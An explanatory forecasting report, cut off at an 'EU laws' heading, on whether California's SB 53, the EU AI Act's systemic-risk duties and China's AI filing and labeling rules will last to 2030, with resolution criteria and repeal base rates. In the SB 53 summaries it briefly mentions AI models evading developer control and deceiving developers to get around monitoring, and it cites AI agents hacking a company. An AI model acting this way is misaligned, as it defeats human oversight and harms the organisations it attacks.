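# Will California's SB 53, the EU's systemic-risk duties and China's AI filing and labeling rules last until 2030?

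## What the three sets of rules require and who enforces them

California, the European Union and China each have binding rules that apply to the companies building the most capable AI models. California's is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering many kinds of AI, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". China's rules are spread over several regulations dating from 2022 to 2025. They require providers of certain online services to file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and to label what their AI generates.

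Forecasting whether these rules will last until 2030 requires knowing their legal details, because a rule can stop constraining developers without being repealed. For example, a legislature can raise a threshold until few companies meet it, or a regulator can leave its powers unused.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model adaptable to many tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both definitions and the duties below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part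 of an online archive of AI laws.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
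- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The state makes each company set its own safety standard and can punish a breach of it, but does not prescribe how safe a model must be. A company with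 a vague framework therefore takes on a lighter burden than one with a precise framework.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a few similar items. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which third parties took part. Companies may include this information in the system cards that many already publish, and may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive material if they describe what they removed and why.

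The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports that stay out of public view. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include:

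- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. But from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary, so outsiders will have some regular evidence of whether the reporting system is in use.

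SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A frontier developer may not prevent such reports or retaliate against employees for making them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees.

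Civil penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The act does not explain how to count violations, so the total a company might owe for a long-running failure is uncertain. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

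Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2026 as the date SB 53 took effect. The act has no expiry date, so it remains law until someone repeals or overrides it. It gives way wherever federal law preempts (displaces) it. The Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers could then satisfy the act's incident-reporting section by following the federal rule. SB 53 would remain in force, but part of its day-to-day operation would move to the federal government.

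The thresholds are harder to change because California's legislature would have to pass a bill. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The classification rule and the duties that follow are in the consolidated text dated 27 July 2026.

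The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can be classed as posing systemic risk. The first is having "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the computing used for training exceeds 10^25 operations. The second is designation by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. European Commission guidance lists capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for designation. A company that trains a model just under the threshold may therefore still face the duties.

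The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's and comes with no revenue test. Any model large enough for SB 53 would also meet the EU presumption if its developer offered it in Europe, while a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, would fall under the EU rules alone. The EU threshold is also easier to change, because Article 51 directs the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. A higher threshold could free many providers from their duties even if the text of those duties stayed the same, so a forecast has to consider changes to the threshold as well as to the Act.

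Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, imposes four duties on providers of systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, "without undue delay";
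- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

These duties add to those that apply to general-purpose models with or without systemic risk, such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

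The mitigation duty goes further than anything in SB 53, because the law imposes it directly and the provider cannot weaken it through its own documents. The duty is very general, and most of the working detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Because the Code is a way of meeting the duties and does not create them, Article 55 would remain in force if a standard replaced the Code.

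The AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes "technical compliance dialogues", its informal exchanges with providers, as its first tool, and keeps the formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Even then, *Article 93 Power to request measures* (Springlex, 2024) says the office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. A provider could therefore change its behavior under pressure from the office without any formal decision.

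The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is the higher one for turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than a single violation of SB 53 could cost. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider, give it a hearing and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

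The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The original timetable, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, also delayed the article on fines. Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### China's filing and labeling rules

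China's rules apply based on the service a company offers, regardless of the amount of computing behind it. The first layer is the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Despite their name, they cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms as well as those that rank, filter or recommend content. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). The provisions do not define those phrases, which are broad enough to cover a chatbot open to the general public.

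Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to make public. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial counterpart grants the filing within 30 working days and publishes a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The provider must also report later changes to the filed information within 10 working days.

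If a provider fails to file, the authorities first warn it and order it to correct the failure, unless another law sets a different penalty. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). A fine that size is trivial for a large company, so suspension matters more commercially.

The second layer covers generative AI. Seven government bodies led by the CAC issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Article 17, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a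 security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that meet the same public-opinion test as in 2022. Article 4 requires services to respect "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

A technical document that supports the Measures gives more detail on what the regulator looks at. Providers that file must carry out a safety assessment and submit the report, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which lists 29 types of risk that make information illegal or unhealthy. The full document names more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar internationally, while others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and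 history, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET also notes that the document requires an assessment of supply-chain security for the hardware and software underneath the model. A national standard on the same subject as the technical document, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

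During inspections, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data, their labeling rules for that data and how their algorithms work. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own, so authorities punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws don't cover a violation, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious, suspend the service. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

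The third layer is labeling. Under China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, providers add two kinds of label. Visible labels show users that a text, image, recording or video came from AI. They are compulsory for the kinds of service listed in an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-made media. Hidden labels go in the file's metadata and identify the provider and the item. A provider may supply content without the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it and the provider keeps logs for at least six months.

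Platforms where people post content must check for these marks. They flag an item as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds traces of AI. App stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labeling materials. A mandatory national standard with the same start date gives the technical method for labeling, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* provides a translation.

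A provider that files an algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment must also submit materials about its labeling. The labeling measures set no separate fine either. The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under existing laws. A penalty for missing labels may therefore cite another statute, which makes enforcement harder for outsiders to trace.

### What the rules are for

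SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, and it excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it covers significant effects from the most capable models on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". This includes large-scale accidents and misuse, and might include harms that kill nobody. Both regimes single out the most powerful models because their capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

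China's filing system mainly tests the content a service produces for the public and how the service might affect public opinion. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at "information content safety and security". A small company with a modest chatbot may have to file, even though its model is far too weak to fall under SB 53 or the EU's systemic-risk duties. The Interim Measures would not cover a very powerful model that a Chinese laboratory used only in-house, whereas SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risk from internal use.

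The same event can therefore strengthen one regime and weaken another, or affect only one of them. Evidence that advanced models are less dangerous than legislators feared would weaken the case for SB 53 and much of the EU's regime, but would give Beijing little reason to stop checking chatbots' political answers. A future Chinese law on catastrophic risk could add to the filing rules rather than replace them.

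### Duties, authorities, penalties and dates

| Rule | Main duties | Authority | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety and transparency | Published safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Attorney general sues; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only | 1 January 2026 |
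| SB 53: whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; anonymous channel at large developers | Courts, on an employee's suit | No fixed sum; injunctions and attorney's fees | 1 January 2026 |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also request withdrawal or recall | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; older models 2 August 2027 |
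| China: algorithm filing | Filing with self-assessment; displayed filing number | CAC and its local counterparts, with other agencies | 100,000 yuan and suspended information updates, unless another law applies | 1 March 2022 |
| China: Interim Measures | Content rules, security assessment, filing | CAC and other agencies | Set by other laws; otherwise suspension of the service | 15 August 2023 |
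| China: labeling measures | Visible and metadata labels; checks by platforms and app stores | Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities | Set by other laws | 1 September 2025 |

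## How to define survival so that a forecast can be checked

In January 2030, two people could agree on every fact about SB 53, California's AI law, and still disagree about whether it had survived. For example, Congress might have overridden the act but written the same duties into federal law, or the act might still be in force even though the attorney general had never enforced it.

Loose wording led to a dispute over a 2016 bet described in Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. The bet was about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish costing under $100 and made mainly from a cultured animal product. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" meant or what counted as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide.

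Forecasters try to prevent this with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* from the forecasting site Metaculus include a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will SB 53 survive?" fails because it is too vague, and Metaculus suggests replacing questions like this with several specific ones. Survival can be split into three questions: is the duty in force, is its substance intact, and do the authorities enforce it?

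### The test date

Survival is judged at the end of 1 January 2030, local time. Most California bills signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next, unless they have an urgency clause or set their own start date, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a bill-tracking page. A repeal of SB 53 signed in October 2029 would therefore normally take effect that day, and the law would count as not having survived.

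Moving the date to 31 December 2030 would add a year, but the added risk would depend on how a rule might end. The risk of an ordinary repeal in California would barely change, because a bill signed in 2030 would normally take effect on 1 January 2031, after the deadline. An act of Congress or a court ruling could take effect during 2030, so SB 53 would face another year of risk from both.

The extra year matters more in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 112*, in its wording before the July 2026 amendments, requires a review of the whole AI Act by 2 August 2029 and, where appropriate, a proposal to amend it. A proposal made that August would have 17 months to pass the Parliament and the Council before the end of 2030, but only five before 1 January 2030, which is very little time for EU legislation.

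The later date also changes which enforcement actions count. A rule is "enforced" if the authority has used its formal powers within the past two years, so the 2030 test counts only actions taken since January 2028 and excludes anything the EU's AI Office did in 2026.

### Is the duty in force?

A duty is in force if it legally binds developers on the test date. For the EU, the test should be whether the AI Act's consolidated text still contains the systemic-risk duties, which are in Article 55, and whether they apply on 1 January 2030. The "In force" label on EUR-Lex, the official database, is not enough because it covers a whole law, and the Act could keep it after legislators had deleted or postponed Article 55. For example, the Act has been in force since 2024, but its duty to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026,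 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Federal preemption could make SB 53 unenforceable without changing California's published code, so the evidence must also include federal statutes and any court orders in effect on the date being checked. If an injunction stops the attorney general from enforcing the act against anyone, SB 53 should count as not having survived, even if an appeal is pending. An order that protects only the company that sued should be assessed under the substance test.

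A court could also strike down part of the act. AGORA's copy of the text includes a severability clause, which keeps the other provisions valid. If only the whistleblower protections remained, few people would say that SB 53 had survived. The question-writer should name the duties that have to remain: the published safety framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports.

In China, survival can be checked against the official text of each rule and any later notice of repeal. Filing and labeling are linked, but they need separate questions because either could end without the other. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) applies the labeling measures to providers covered by three earlier regulations, including the Interim Measures on generative AI. If Beijing repealed the Interim Measures without updating that reference, it could become unclear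 who has to label.

### Is its substance intact?

A rule keeps its substance if the leading developers still face its main duties and a real penalty for ignoring them. One way to define "leading" is to name a public ranking in advance and take the top five developers that offer models in the jurisdiction. The rule would have to bind at least three of them. For China, the ranking should be based on public use, because the rules there don't depend on computing power. The test for penalties could require that the maximum be at least a tenth of its 2026 level or, in China, that authorities can still suspend services. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but everyone can see them in advance.

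The EU should have the best evidence, because *Article 52* of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to confidentiality. If the list is missing or outdated when the forecast is checked, forecasters can compare public estimates of training compute with the Act's compute threshold. Coverage can also change while the threshold stays the same, because Article 52 lets a provider above it argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

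SB 53 requires no such list, so the evidence would be the thresholds and the documents companies publish under the act. A developer could also escape part of the act less visibly, with no change to the law, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

### Do the authorities enforce it?

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Act was "fully enforced" and listed the Commission's powers, up to recalling a model. The AI Office had taken a more modest step on 24 August, when it sent providers its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

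Those requests are enough to meet the definition of "enforced". The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer, so sending one is a use of formal power. But many people take "enforced" to mean more than this. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups urging EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines follow the requests. To cover this stricter meaning, a forecaster can ask separately whether the authority has fined or sued a developer, or ordered it to change something.

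On the stricter question, the absence of EU fines on 1 January 2030 would be weak evidence that the Commission had given up. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, and an information request or the opening of proceedings restarts that period. A breach in December 2026 could bring a first fine in December 2031.

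If only powers in SB 53 itself count, California's test is harder to meet than the EU's, because the act lets the attorney general enforce it only by suing. To match the EU test, a public demand for documents that cites SB 53 should also count. Incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services should not, because they show companies complying rather than an authority using its powers.

The same reasoning excludes routine filing approvals in China. A warning, correction order or suspension for an unfiled or unlabeled service should count, even if the notice cites another statute. A test that counted only fines would miss much of what Chinese regulators do. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains that regulators dropped the fines proposed in the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures to better balance regulation and technological development.

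Some enforcement happens out of public view, particularly in China. If no official notice or credible report shows any enforcement, the question has to resolve as no, and forecasters should allow for that when they set their probabilities.

Anyone can check the text of a law in minutes, but judging its substance could take days. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. *Improving judgments of existential risk* treats this tension between rigor and relevance as a basic problem for forecasting tournaments and recommends a portfolio of questions. Keeping the three tests separate prevents a dispute about substance from delaying the answer on whether the law is in force.

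### Hard cases

**A federal law replaces SB 53 with equal duties.** SB 53 is no longer in force, so it fails the first test. The answer to a separate question, whether it was replaced, is yes if the federal law requires published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports from the leading developers and penalizes violations. Voluntary commitments would not qualify. If California merely accepts a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, SB 53 passes the first test, because a developer that opts into the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53.

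**The EU raises its threshold until few models qualify.** The duties would still be in force, so the substance test would decide the case. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 operations and only two of the top five developers had models above it, the rule would fail that test unless the Commission designated a model from at least one of the others. Leading models could also fall below an unchanged threshold if developers learned to build them with much less computing.

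**A higher-ranking regulation absorbs a Chinese interim measure.** This would not be surprising for the 2023 rules, which still have "interim" in their title (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The original rules would no longer be in force, but a new regulation that kept the security assessment and the filing would count as a replacement. SB 53 should be treated the same way so that the comparison between countries is fair. The simplest solution is to give two probabilities for each regime, one that the original rule survives and one that either the original or a replacement does.

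A law should also count as surviving if it is only renumbered or re-enacted. If California moved SB 53 to another part of its code, for example, a question tied to the section numbers would resolve as "no" although nothing had changed for developers. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists such "spurious resolutions" among the common failures.

**A law stays in force but no one applies it.** It passes the first two tests and fails the third. The authority may have lost interest, or companies may be complying so well that it has nothing to do. The enforcement test can't distinguish between these explanations, so a "no" means only that the authority did not publicly use its powers. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check on whether a question's headline is stronger or weaker than its criteria. In this case, the headline "Will SB 53 survive?" is too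 strong if the criteria cover only the text of the law.

Some cases will fit none of these rules. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts writing the details in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for settling details later. Both approaches can be used here, with written rules for the likely cases and a named panel to decide the rest according to the question's stated purpose.

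### Turning yearly risks into a probability

If a rule's yearly loss rate, h, stays constant, its chance of being in force after n years is (1 − h)^n, because it has to survive each year in turn. With h = 10%, the chance is 73% after three years, roughly the time from December 2026 to the test date, and 66% after four years, roughly the end of 2030.

The chance that a rule is both in force and enforced is the chance that it is in force multiplied by the chance that it is enforced if in force. If those are 73% and 70%, the result is about 51%. The substance test adds another factor, the chance that a rule in force keeps its substance. If that is 80%, and authorities have a 70% chance of enforcing an intact rule, the chance of passing all three tests is about 41%. All the inputs in this arithmetic are invented for illustration.

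Companies have less reason to fight a law that authorities seldom apply, so the laws that survive may include many of these. The probability that a law is enforced, given that it is in force, could therefore be lower than the regulator's general reputation suggests.

Most rules can end in more than one way. Suppose SB 53 had a 5% yearly chance of federal preemption, a 4% chance of repeal and a 2% chance of defeat in court. Adding these gives 11%, which slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts years in which more than one happens. If the three events are independent, the yearly chance of losing the law is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98), or 10.6%. The gap grows with the risks. Two independent events with chances of 40% and 50% add up to 90%, but the chance that at least one happens is 70%. Forecasters can add the chances directly if they define each one as the chance that this event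 ends the law first.

A constant yearly rate can also mislead because elections and scheduled reviews concentrate the risk in certain years. The EU, for example, has to evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and review the whole Act by August 2029, and it holds parliamentary elections in 2029. With a different rate for each year, the chance of surviving all three years is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). Rates of 2%, 4% and 24% give a 72% chance, almost the same as a constant 10%. But once a rule has survived the first two years, its chance of surviving the third is 76% under the uneven rates, compared with 90% under the constant rate.

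### When one event could affect several regimes

Suppose each of the three regimes has a 70% chance of survival. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three survive is about 34%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, depending on how the outcomes are linked.

A single event could affect several regimes at once. A global AI pact could replace several of them, and Uuk summarizes a *Financial Times* report that the EU is renewing its push for one after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. A serious incident could strengthen several, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents like OpenAI agents' hacking of the AI company Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably recur.

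Suppose a harmful shared event has a 25% chance of happening, and each regime has a 40% chance of survival if it happens and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Each regime's overall chance of survival is still 70%. Multiplying the three separate chances would give a 34% chance that all three survive and about a 3% chance that all three are lost. With the shared event, those chances rise to 40% and 6%, because linked regimes tend to survive or fail together.

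An event can also make one regime more likely to survive and another less likely. For example, a pact that led Congress to pass a national law might end SB 53 through preemption while increasing support for the EU's duties. If events like this dominate, the chance that all three original rules survive could be lower than the product of their separate chances.

*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, offers a practical way to handle such links. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters to build trees of questions about AI risk, in which the answer to one question changes the probabilities of those that follow. For these three regimes, a forecaster could first estimate the chance of a global pact by the end of 2028, then each regime's chance of survival with and without one. Within each branch, it is reasonable to multiply the three survival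 chances to estimate the chance that all three regimes survive, provided no other shared event links them. The overall estimate is the average of the two branch results, weighted by how likely each branch is.

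## How often comparable rules have been repealed, overridden or left unenforced

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the details of the case. The base rate needed here is the share of comparable rules that are repealed, overridden or left unenforced each year. AI laws are too new to provide that figure, so it has to come from statistical studies of how long laws last and from a small set of older technology and business rules that resemble those of California, the EU and China.

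### Studies of how long laws last

No government publication lists the laws that the US Congress has repealed, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) built a list in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They didn't count the laws that Congress could have repealed, so their figure isn't the share of laws repealed, but it does allow a rough ceiling. Eighty-nine repeals in 135 years is about 0.66 a year. If only 100 major laws had been on the books at any time (a low guess for a period that includes the New Deal), each would have faced a yearly risk of repeal of about 0.7%.

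That risk varied widely. According to the two political scientists' own summary, *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), repeals cluster when a united majority takes power after a long time in the minority. In their model, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity increased the probability of repeal by 208% for the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995, but made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade. Tax laws and wartime laws were the most likely to be repealed.

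Ragusa's earlier study of landmark laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 gives a higher figure. Before the 2010 midterm elections, he used it in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* to estimate the chance that Congress would repeal part of the new Affordable Care Act within two years. His estimate was 52% if Republicans won only the House, which they did. That is about 31% a year, and a law facing that risk every year would have a one-in-three chance of going three years without a partial repeal.

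But Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress removed a single provision, and he guessed that this one had about 1,300. Congress did remove one in 2011, a tax-reporting requirement for businesses, but the rest of the act survived a determined attempt at repeal in 2017. Treating the 31% as the chance of losing the whole law would have been a serious mistake. Ragusa's finding about timing is more useful than that figure. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell. If AI laws follow the same pattern, the risk for all three regimes will still be rising in 2030.

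Amendments are more common than repeals and have different causes. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that major US laws were more likely to be amended if diverse coalitions, rather than a strong, unified majority, had written them. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, at least over long periods. Both could be right, because a compromise may need frequent adjustment but leave few people determined to abolish it. One party controlled California's government when SB 53 passed, so these findings suggest that the law is somewhat protected from amendment but less protected from repeal.

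In a report on a later project, Maltzman and Shipan add that companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect to disappear. A widespread belief that Congress will soon override SB 53 could therefore weaken the law even if Congress never acts.

There is less evidence on the EU. Borghetto and Maeder (2014), in *EU law revisions and legislative drift*, followed 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003 and found that major revisions became more likely as decision-makers' preferences moved away from those of the people who had passed the law. Their abstract gives no yearly rate. Ovadek (2025) found that 42,856 of the 204,581 legal acts the EU had ever adopted, or 21%, were in force. That figure is almost no help in predicting how long a law like the AI Act will last, because the total includes many routine measures with a short natural life, and about two-thirds of the acts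 adopted in 2024 were secondary measures based on other legislation.

### State technology laws in the United States

Congress has at least once overridden a California technology law before it took effect. In September 2003 the state banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it, with damages of $1,000 per message. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act that December, and it took effect on 1 January 2004, the day California's ban was due to start. The federal act let companies send such email until the recipient objected. It displaced state rules written specifically for commercial email, including California's consent requirement, except those against falsehood and deception.

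By contrast, California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020, is still in force despite two serious federal bills that would have displaced much of it. A House committee approved the first by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, but California's representatives objected to the preemption and the full House never voted on the bill. A lopsided committee vote is thus weak evidence that a federal law will follow. In June 2024 the committee's leaders canceled a vote on the second bill at the last minute.

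California's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, survived legal challenges but went unenforced for more than two years. The Justice Department sued on 30 September 2018, the day the governor signed the law, and California agreed not to enforce it while a related case went through the courts. The department dropped its suit in February 2021, after a change of president, and a federal judge refused the industry's request for an injunction two weeks later.

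Colorado's AI Act is the closest match in subject, and it failed. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while complaining of its "complex compliance regime". It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as hiring or lending systems, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess the system's impact and run a risk-management program. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the original start date as February 2026. After two attempts at reform failed, the legislature only postponed the start, at the last minute, to 30 June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

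Then x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. The attorney general and the company jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, and the court barred him from opening even an investigation until 14 days after it ruled on x.AI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement passed in that session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The 2024 act will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

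The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain any such decision that goes against them. It also gives people the right to correct data and ask for human review. But it drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments, so this case counts as a loss rather than a replacement.

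Colorado's repeal also fits the congressional studies badly, because no new majority had taken power. Democrats ran the state throughout, and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the original bill and its replacement. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The pressure came from industry, the governor and outside the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation that also lay behind the Trump administration's preemption efforts and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its AI Act. A forecaster who treats Colorado as independent evidence and then adjusts for federal pressure would count some of that pressure twice.

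Two of these four laws were lost in a combined total of about 17 years since signing (counting the survivors to the end of 2025), or roughly 12% a year. Both were lost before they had started to operate. The privacy law and the net neutrality law have operated for a combined total of about 11 years without either being lost. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a true loss rate of 24% a year would still produce such a record about one time in twenty.

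The result also depends a lot on which cases are included. California's 2022 social media transparency law, AB 587, is an obvious one to include because, like SB 53, it required companies to report on their own policies. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law's central reporting duties, on how platforms define and moderate categories such as hate speech, probably violated the First Amendment. The state later agreed not to enforce them. Counting AB 587 as a loss raises the rate to about 16% a year measured from signing, or about 9% a year measured from when a law takes effect. The second figure is more relevant to SB 53, which has applied since January 2026.

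### EU laws

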